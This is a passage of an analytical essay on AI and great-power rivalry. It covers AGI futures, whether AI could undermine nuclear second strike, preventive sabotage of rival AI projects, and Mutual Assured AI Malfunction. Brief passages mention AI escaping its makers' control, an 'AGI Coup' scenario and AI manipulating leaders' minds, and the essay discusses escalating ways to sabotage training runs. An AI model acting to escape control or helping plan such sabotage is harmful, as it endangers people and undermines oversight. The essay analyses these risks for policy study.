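These shares depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. Sytsma let the yearly rate at which a technology lead reinforces itself vary evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The top of the range is also mostly guesswork. Sytsma reached it by assuming that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would last as a gap between the two countries.

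Sytsma tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer and then did all it could to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more computing capacity. This prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the runs where AI was not improving itself, but in only about 12 per cent of those where it was. A government that believed AI was improving itself would therefore want to act very early, even on weak evidence.

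### Who would gain?

The winner need not be a single state. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures, arranged by who develops AGI and who gains from it. They revised these futures after interviewing 26 experts on AI and geopolitics.

| Outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
| --- | --- | --- |
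| United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (Chinese dominance) |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

In Pavel and colleagues' "Cold War 2" scenario, the United States and China develop roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. They count this as a gain for America's adversaries. AI could therefore end American dominance by making the two countries more equal, without giving anyone a decisive advantage. In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny chips to their rivals, while AGI helps defenders about as much as attackers. Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether leading would bring a decisive advantage or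 whether following closely behind would be good enough.

The table lists these futures for their importance, not their likelihood, so it doesn't show which outcome to expect. It also has no separate row for a world in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. The paper includes that possibility in the first two rows, on the grounds that such a change would usually favour one side. That outcome might matter most to a middle-sized country that relies on American protection.

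A country that adopts AGI late could even overtake the leader. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents, misuse and disruption will eat into the benefits of AI, so a country that handles them better may do better in the long run. Jackson illustrates this with a late adopter whose costs are 5 per cent lower. Say that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and that the leader's costs are 90, so it gains 10. The follower starts three years later but its costs are 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. It catches up after *t* years, where

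10 × *t* = 14.5 × (*t* − 3),

which gives a little under ten years. If the leader's costs were only 20, the same 5 per cent advantage would leave the follower behind for 243 years. Resilience therefore decides the contest only if AI is nearly as harmful as it is useful. Even then the follower has to remain free to compete for ten years, and a leader with a wonder weapon might not allow it.

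## Could AI take away a country's ability to strike back?

The most valuable wonder weapon would be one that could disarm a nuclear rival, because a country that can still retaliate has some protection even against a much richer and better-armed opponent.

Experts have predicted before that countries would lose the ability to strike back. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that new sensors and data analysis may expose mobile missiles and submarines, so that states can no longer guarantee a nuclear response. Mutual vulnerability seems to have lasted some 20 years since the first warning, so anyone who forecasts that AI will end it needs to explain what AI would add.

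An attacker can try to destroy a rival's weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles that survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined these methods in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and they doubt that AI will make any of them reliable. James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains preventive war, is more confident. He argues in his chapter in the Perry World House collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability.

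By contrast, Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a country with a large AI lead could be able to disarm a rival by the mid-2030s. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. Goldstein and Salib report his claim that superintelligent AI could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

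Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to taking away a country's ability to strike back has always been money, since none of the tasks involved is physically impossible, and he expects AI to make them cheap. Fearon thinks the obstacle is that thousands of uncertain steps must all go right the first time.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

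AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals. A faint sound on sonar, a small disturbance in the local magnetic field and a trace of a wake on a satellite image might each be inconclusive alone but together reveal a submarine. Pimpale imagines large constellations of radar and laser satellites that would find submarines, and underwater drones that would then follow them. He concedes that the satellites would reveal a submarine's position only for a while, so his plan depends on the drones.

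Today's underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, so some drones would also have to operate in waters those countries defend. A defender can jam sensors or use decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of any enemy navy.

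The attacker would have to find all the submarines at the same time, because just one may carry up to 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people usually realise. The submarines were noisy, and to reach the open Atlantic they had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to fix these problems. Winter-Levy doesn't think the Americans could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union, partly because it had so many other weapons. Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from submarines and normally keeps just one on patrol, so a breakthrough in tracking would threaten it much sooner.

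### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China put many of their missiles on large trucks. If we ignore its need for roads, a truck that left a known position *t* hours ago at speed *v* could be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². An attacker that can't locate the truck has to bombard the whole area, and it has a limited number of warheads. Seeing the truck twice as often cuts the area to a quarter, while a truck that drives twice as fast makes it four times as large.

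AI seems better suited to finding mobile missile launchers than to finding submarines. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could study all of them. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so other countries have plenty of pictures for training an AI to recognise them.

Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, together with hacked phones, drones and sensors in space, already lets states track moving targets that they used to lose. He compares this with car insurers' phone apps, which learn a customer's habits well enough to distinguish a parent's driving from a teenager's. The comparison shows how much a pattern of movement can reveal, but insurers' customers install the app in return for a discount, whereas a missile crew can leave its phones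 at the base and its commanders can deliberately change its habits.

Some defences are simple. Crews can hide trucks under netting, bridges or trees, move them at night or under cloud, and build decoys. If 100 launchers each had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would have 1,000 targets. At two warheads per target, it would need 2,000 warheads, more than the 1,770 the United States now has deployed. In a crisis the defender could also attack the satellites, but that might start a war.

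The defender can also make its movements random. Fearon points out that if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two options, no AI can predict the result, because it lacks the information. Randomness stops an enemy from working out in advance where a truck will be, but it doesn't hide a truck that a satellite is already tracking.

To find every weapon, an attacker has to merge the readings of many sensors into one accurate picture, a task called sensor fusion. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that the attacker's version of this problem may be impossible to solve in any useful time, however good the computer. He also thinks AI will help the side that is hiding its weapons by designing better deceptions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence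 for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine".

Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Many problems that are impossible to solve perfectly have good approximate solutions, and an AI might find one. But a good approximation may not be enough for an attacker that has to find everything, especially when the defender is making the problem as hard as it can. Geist's argument about deception seems more useful than his argument about computing, because it doesn't require a proof that no clever method exists.

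### Shooting down the missiles

An attacker with good missile defences wouldn't need a perfect first strike. But a defence against Russia or China might have to track hundreds of missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them all in less than half an hour. AI could predict their paths faster, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps design lighter interceptors. But it needs data on what decoys look like to recognise them. Rivals hide that data, and they could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

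Cost also favours the side firing missiles. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. He argues that if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, it would become rational to build more interceptors.

That would be a hundredfold fall in price, and his own evidence suggests a much smaller one. He looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies to see how much of their spending goes on work AI could do. Research and administration made up about half the spending at one company and about 70 per cent at the other. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on making and launching rockets, which includes some office work but also materials and welding. AI might still invent a much cheaper kind of interceptor, but we can't judge that from the accounts.

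### Golden Dome

The United States is already trying to build a much larger missile defence. In 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in space, and said it would cost about $175 billion and take about three years. Winter-Levy mentions a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

The estimates are so high partly because interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only a few are near any particular missile when it launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile. At that rate, 50,000 interceptors would stop about 31 such missiles launched together from one place. Pimpale's plan calls for tens of thousands of interceptors, so they would be useful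 only after a first strike had destroyed nearly all of the other side's missiles.

In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling the plan deeply destabilising. They objected that it would combine missile defences with the means to destroy missiles before launch, which is the combination an attacker would want. Later that month the Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling the system a sovereign matter for the United States.

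Russia started preparing for better American defences long before Golden Dome. Fearon thinks that Russian worries about missile defence, and the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited it, contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel very long distances on its own. *Armageddon on Autopilot*, the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg's version of an article by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, also lists nuclear-powered cruise missiles, manoeuvring hypersonic warheads and nuclear anti-satellite weapons. It forecasts that China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Golden Dome can't explain all of that growth, because China was already building its new silos by 2021, but a larger arsenal is one of the easiest ways to counter a missile shield.

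Even a perfect missile defense wouldn't stop every bomb. A desperate state could use undersea drones against ports or smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's country and hide them there. Fearon points to the large quantities of drugs smuggled across borders, and to Ukraine's success in hiding drones deep inside Russia to attack airfields. He suggests it would be remarkable if AI could catch the smugglers too. Hidden bombs would be very dangerous, though, because the state that planted them would have trouble keeping control of them, and an enemy that found one might conclude that an attack had begun.

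### Disabling the command system

Even the sceptics find cyberattack the hardest method to assess. The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links. AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but could use AI to delay it or make its operators doubt what they see.

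Other parts of the system don't depend on software. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough that they would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. States can disconnect their most important computers from outside networks, and Fearon suggests protecting the remaining radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are an old technology that can work without modern computers.

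An attacker would also struggle to learn whether its malware worked. It couldn't test the malware on the real system, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war. It would have to use a copy, but it would know too little about the original to make a good one. It would also need to stay undetected inside the enemy's networks for a long time, and a single software update could ruin its plan.

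Even a successful cyberattack would probably have only a temporary effect, and might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure its missiles would be launched even if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for giving the attacker more time. A few hours of confusion might let it hunt for weapons it had missed, so that it no longer had to destroy every weapon at once.

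### How sure could an attacker be?

If an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 100 weapons in an arsenal, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, it is about 90 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 10 | All 100 | All 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
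| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

In the earlier bargaining example, even a state in steep decline needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of escaping retaliation. To be that sure against 100 weapons, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

Methods of preventing retaliation that are too weak alone can be dangerous together. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons and a first strike has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has a 37 per cent chance of escaping all retaliation. If missile defences also have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each weapon that survives, only one weapon in 1,000 gets through on average, and the attacker's chance of escaping all retaliation rises to 90 per cent.

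All these figures assume that each weapon succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. An attacker might use the same AI to find every launcher. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a new kind of decoy fools the AI completely, the attack has at most a 90 per cent chance of success.

But shared causes can also help the attacker. Suppose the chance of destroying each weapon is still 99 per cent, but it all depends on one breakthrough, such as a way to see through seawater. The attacker then destroys every weapon if the breakthrough works and none if it doesn't. The chance of complete success is now 99 per cent instead of 37. On average one weapon survives in both cases, but a failure now leaves the victim with its whole arsenal. A government that was reckless enough might prefer that gamble, because a 1 per cent risk of retaliation is below the 5 per cent limit from the bargaining example.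 The same risk would be too high if the loss from retaliation were ten times as great.

A government couldn't know which of these situations it was in. It could test a sensor or an interceptor, but not a surprise attack on every nuclear weapon in Russia. Fearon thinks AI couldn't reliably estimate the odds either, because its simulations would rest on guesses nobody could check. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty, but the president would still have to wonder whether some of them were decoys.

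The defender can't be sure its retaliation would work either, because no country has tested its whole system under a real attack. Fearon's argument therefore gives a nervous defender little reassurance, even though it gives a careful attacker good reason to hold back.

### Does an attack have to be perfect?

On Waltz's view, deterrence would survive a strike that destroyed most of Russia's weapons, since even a tenth of them could devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, an American aim since McNamara's time, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That difference matters most to a government that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway, so partial success would probably matter a great deal in a bad crisis but little otherwise.

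North Korea is Fearon's main example of how much protection a small arsenal can give. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon argues that before the nuclear age, a great power could have overrun such a country unless another protected it. He compares brinkmanship between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids the risk of nuclear war it will accept, and the Kim family would bid very high to stay in power.

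North Korea is an imperfect example because nuclear weapons are not its only deterrent. Its artillery already made war unattractive in 1994, 12 years before its first nuclear test, and it has China as an ally. It is also one of the countries that AI would threaten first, because it has so few weapons that an attacker would need much less precision (see near the left of the table above). North Korea shows how well nuclear deterrence works today, but Russia would be a better example of deterrence that could survive AI.

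*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches a similar conclusion about who is vulnerable. It argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China even if it won the race to AGI, since China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its deterrent might protect it only for a while as it fell further behind economically. The smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm.

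### Could a fast advance open a window?

So far, defenders have always had time to respond. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial question is whether AI gives a state new military abilities faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, a disarming strike may look possible for a time.

How long a rival is exposed depends heavily on the type of advance. Suppose the leading country develops new software for finding launchers in three months. Its rival notices six months after the work began and takes another two years to build decoys, so it is exposed for 27 months. If the leading country instead spends three years building interceptors in plain view, the rival notices at once and responds in two years, before the interceptors are ready. Better analysis of data that a country already collects is therefore more worrying than a huge new network of satellites, because other countries may not know that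 anything has changed.

But a secret advantage is hard to use for anything except a surprise attack. If the country leading in AI revealed that it could find every Chinese launcher, China would know it had a weakness and could try to fix it. And the software would only find the launchers. The military would still have to plan the attack, practise it without anyone noticing and persuade a president to order it.

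According to the forum post, if the United States had acquired a modern long-range missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could build less vulnerable forces. That is plausible, but the United States had a large nuclear lead in the early 1950s and didn't attack. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess how bad losing an AI race would be. That should make them more afraid of the war.

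Pimpale replies, citing work by Lieber and Press, that very accurate missiles could destroy their targets with small warheads and little fallout, so a future attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. This is more convincing for silos, which don't move, than for trucks and submarines. An attacker that knows only roughly where a truck is needs large warheads or many of them.

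Fearon suspects that many arguments about superintelligence answer each objection by assuming AI has whatever power would overcome it. He compares them to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He accepts that AI able to control people's minds, including those of generals and presidents, could defeat nuclear deterrence. But he finds this scenario fanciful, and thinks that if it happened, we might have several worse problems than nuclear weapons.

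For the large nuclear powers, the sceptics have the better case over the next several years. Their case is weaker for small arsenals. It is also weaker if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, because nearly every countermeasure takes time to build. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves say that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion, and they want governments to prepare for one even if they think it unlikely.

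### The danger of being afraid

Leaders act on what they believe AI can do, as Mitre warned, so the fear of losing its deterrent can change a country's behavior even if the deterrent survives. A government that fears for its weapons can build more, plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, or let junior commanders fire without orders. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder, but also makes an accident more likely or more destructive.

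Launching on warning means acting before anyone can be sure that an attack is real. Suppose a government thinks a warning has a 20 per cent chance of being genuine. It can wait if most of its weapons would survive an attack, but if it expects to lose nearly all of them, it has to either launch them or risk losing them. Launching would save its chance to retaliate, but it would also make nuclear war certain when there was an 80 per cent chance that no attack was coming. Petrov's false alarm in 1983 would have been much more dangerous if his superiors had thought they had only minutes to save their arsenal.

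The risk of a mistaken launch also grows as more people are able to launch. To take an example with invented numbers, if 20 commanders could each fire without permission, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so by mistake in any year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 2 per cent a year and 18 per cent over ten years. A government that frightened its rival into such a policy could easily end up less safe than before.

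A government could also automate the decision to strike back. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more countries might build systems like Perimeter, perhaps ones that launch automatically unless somebody cancels the launch at regular intervals. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that a state might use such a system to bully others as well as to deter an attack. If Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear war against anyone who helped Estonia, NATO might not believe the threat, but it might if a computer controlled the launch and nobody could stop it.

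They tried this story on more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 people from the general public, telling some that people controlled the Russian weapons and others that an automatic system did. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the automatic threat made the public over 13 per cent more likely to expect Russia to use nuclear weapons, and made the politicians about 9 per cent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most people's answers didn't change, and the figure for politicians comes from a small sample. But the result gives states a reason to claim to have an automatic system even if they don't.

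The main international response has been to promise that people will stay in charge. In 2022 the United States said it would "maintain a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France later made similar promises. In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on a simpler statement that people should control the decision. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, although both countries published the same sentence.

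These promises still allow AI in the rest of the system. Chris McGuire, a former American official who took part in the same interview, thinks a complete ban would be a mistake because AI could greatly improve early warning. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) makes the same argument and adds that AI could make retaliatory forces more resilient. A better warning system might have prevented the false alarm that Petrov faced.

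Keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions may not be much of a safeguard if AI supplies all of that person's information. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. He also expects AI to leave leaders less time to think. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly warn that today's systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Kimball wants a binding promise of human control, automatic "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and an end to plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. The countries most frightened by AI would find it hardest to give up those plans, because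 they would be the least confident that their weapons would survive an attack.

A country that fears for its weapons can also try to stop its rival from getting far enough ahead in AI to threaten them. Pimpale thinks this could work better than building more silos, because a rival with cheap AI labour might be able to counter the silos for less than they cost to build. But the country would have to act before its rival had trained the most capable systems, which would be long before it could know whether its weapons were in danger.

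## Would states attack a rival's AI projects, and could the threat of attack keep the peace?

A state could attack a rival's AI projects by means short of war. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, defines preventive attack to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. States have already used or considered most of these kinds of attack against nuclear programmes. So a government could rule out war with a nuclear-armed rival and still try to ruin the rival's training runs, the long computations that produce new models.

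### Who would have a reason to attack?

Burdette and Demelash rate the chance of preventive war over AGI as low. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A retitled version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

A state without AGI has more to fear from a rival's project, but it would have to attack before anyone had seen what AGI could do, and its target would be the country that was ahead. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AGI would cause it a loss of 100, while a preventive attack would cause it a certain loss of 40. The expected loss from waiting is 30, so it waits. Now suppose the government has AGI itself and can see how powerful it is. It might put the chance that a rival's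 AGI would be as harmful at 90 per cent, and its new weapons might cut the loss from attacking to 20. The expected loss from waiting is then 90, so attacking looks much better.

The American nuclear monopoly is a reason not to rely on this too much. The United States knew what its new weapon could do and still didn't attack, mainly because nobody could see how to finish the war that would follow. A state with a monopoly on AGI would be more dangerous if it thought it could finish such a war.

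According to the newsletter Import AI, the researchers conclude that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Mueller also thinks leaders' beliefs matter more for stability than the real pace of progress. He lists four things enthusiasts say AGI could give a state: weapons nobody can defend against, protection from nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and control over what people in other countries believe. A leader who expects a rival to gain all four has a motive to attack, even if AGI would provide none of them.

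Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks countries would need more than a few years after that to work it into their economies and armed forces. He also suggests that China might not want to attack American projects, because it could let the Americans develop AGI first, steal what they learned and try to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

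Rendall and colleagues have other reasons for doubting that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres would risk national destruction to stop something that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

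Leaders may already be taking AI more seriously than the science-fiction argument assumes. Rendall and his co-authors themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may have meant only that the leader in AI would be richer and better armed, but a nervous Chinese planner would have to consider that he might have meant more than that.

A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI projects. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it. Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that if a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to gain leverage.

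A race would be dangerous even if no country attacked another. The country that started it might lose, or its developers might be too rushed to make sure they could control what they built. Rendall and his co-authors point out that disbelief in superintelligence makes leaders less likely to attack a rival's project, but also less careful about their own.

Americans who want to race to superintelligence often assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that if this is true, and if states put survival first, racing invites a war between great powers. Anyone who believes that winning would put China at America's mercy should expect China to try to prevent it. The argument is weaker if Chinese leaders don't expect such an advantage, but then the United States would be relying on them to misunderstand the situation.

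### Sabotage as a prisoner's dilemma

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but both countries end up sabotaging each other. The invented payoffs below have that structure, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

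| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

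Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate. If each state values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and one act of sabotage ends cooperation for good, then cooperating forever is worth 3/0.1, or 30. Sabotaging is worth 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which comes to 4 + 9, or 13, so the two states should be able to cooperate.

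The prospect of losing future cooperation would not prevent sabotage if the prize were large enough. For example, if sabotage let a state win the race to a wonder weapon worth 30, the sabotage would be worth 30 + 9, or 39.

Root's last model includes dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that doesn't do what its makers want. These could give them a reason to cooperate on stopping the technology from spreading. Suppose each country's sabotage adds some chance of a disaster that would lower each country's payoff by 100. In the table above, a country gains only 1 by sabotaging, so it would be better off cooperating if its sabotage raised the chance of disaster by more than 1 percentage point.

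With the wonder weapon, the risk has to be much greater. Suppose a state gains 30 by sabotaging a rival that cooperates, and the rival loses 30. Sabotage would have to raise the risk of disaster by more than 31 percentage points before cooperation was the better choice whatever the other state did. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, about 3 points would be enough. Whether shared danger brings the two governments together therefore depends on how bad they think the disaster would be compared with being dominated by a rival, which can't be learned from a model. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* studies a related choice, whether to speed up the development of AGI.

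### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If states are likely to sabotage each other's AI projects, the prospect might deter them from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They argue that no great power would let a rival race towards a strategic monopoly. Other states would want to disable the rival's project because it could dominate them if it kept control of a superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it lost control.

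They describe MAIM as the default, meaning that it follows from the present situation without a treaty, because AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the details. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix all this would fall behind its competitors.

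A state could respond to a dangerous project in steps. It would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then sabotage the project covertly, so that training failed or produced a poor model. If that didn't work, it could turn to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, it could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

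Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect MAIM to stay stable by itself. They recommend that states explain these steps to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want states to improve their ability to disable AI projects without bombs, build large data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from smugglers and reckless governments. They expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections, which would let a government check what a rival's data centre was doing. They hope that MAIM will prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

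States probably can sabotage each other's AI projects today, but that doesn't mean they are deterring each other, because a threat deters only if its target knows about it. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees little sign that either government expects a sudden, decisive shift. He writes that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, and think that putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change as officials understand the danger, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is a reasonable forecast, but it isn't evidence that MAIM already exists.

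IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the forecast into three claims that lead to two conclusions. An argument like this can be weaker than it looks. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34 per cent.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it threaten? | Cities and most of the population | AI projects, and at the extreme other assets |
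| When would a state carry it out? | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival completes a dangerous project |
| Is the trigger visible? | Yes, though a warning of attack can be false | Often not, because much of the progress happens inside computers |
| Does the damage last? | For generations | Perhaps weeks for a spoiled training run, years for a ruined chip factory |
| Would the victim know who did it? | Almost certainly | Yes for a missile strike, perhaps not for covert sabotage |
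| Are both sides equally exposed? | Roughly, once both have a secure second strike | No, since a state with little AI has little to lose |

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM and MAD are very different, and say the comparison was mainly a teaching aid. MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because a state would disable a rival's project before it could do any harm. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it pre-emption, though strictly it is prevention.

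Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both being able to launch one. Under MAIM, each side's most valuable technology is exposed, and a rival has to attack it before it is finished. This situation is closer to the reciprocal fear of attack that Schelling studied.

Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that Russia could threaten American data centres, but the United States couldn't deter Russia by threatening its small AI industry in return. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country like Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. They see this as a danger of superintelligence in general. That seems right, but it means "mutual" describes at most the relationship between the United States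 and China.

### How certain would sabotage have to be?

MAIM threatens a state with much less harm than MAD does, so the threat has to be much more reliable to deter. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary on MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objects that a state which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The state might as well continue and hope that its project isn't sabotaged.

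Suppose a project is worth 100 to a state if it succeeds and costs 10 to attempt. If a rival has a chance *s* of stopping it, carrying on is worth 100 × (1 − *s*) − 10. Giving up is worth nothing. The state will therefore carry on unless *s* is above 90 per cent. If the attack also does other damage worth *D*, and the state could get *A* by choosing a safer kind of AI instead, it will be deterred when

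*s* > (90 − *A*) / (100 + *D*).

| Other damage from the attack (*D*) | Value of a safer alternative (*A*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 50 | 0 | 60% |
| 0 | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 40 | 33% |
| 1,000 (nuclear retaliation) | 0 | 8% |

Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is quite unlikely, as Brodie thought, but a threat to destroy only a rival's AI project won't deter the rival unless the sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

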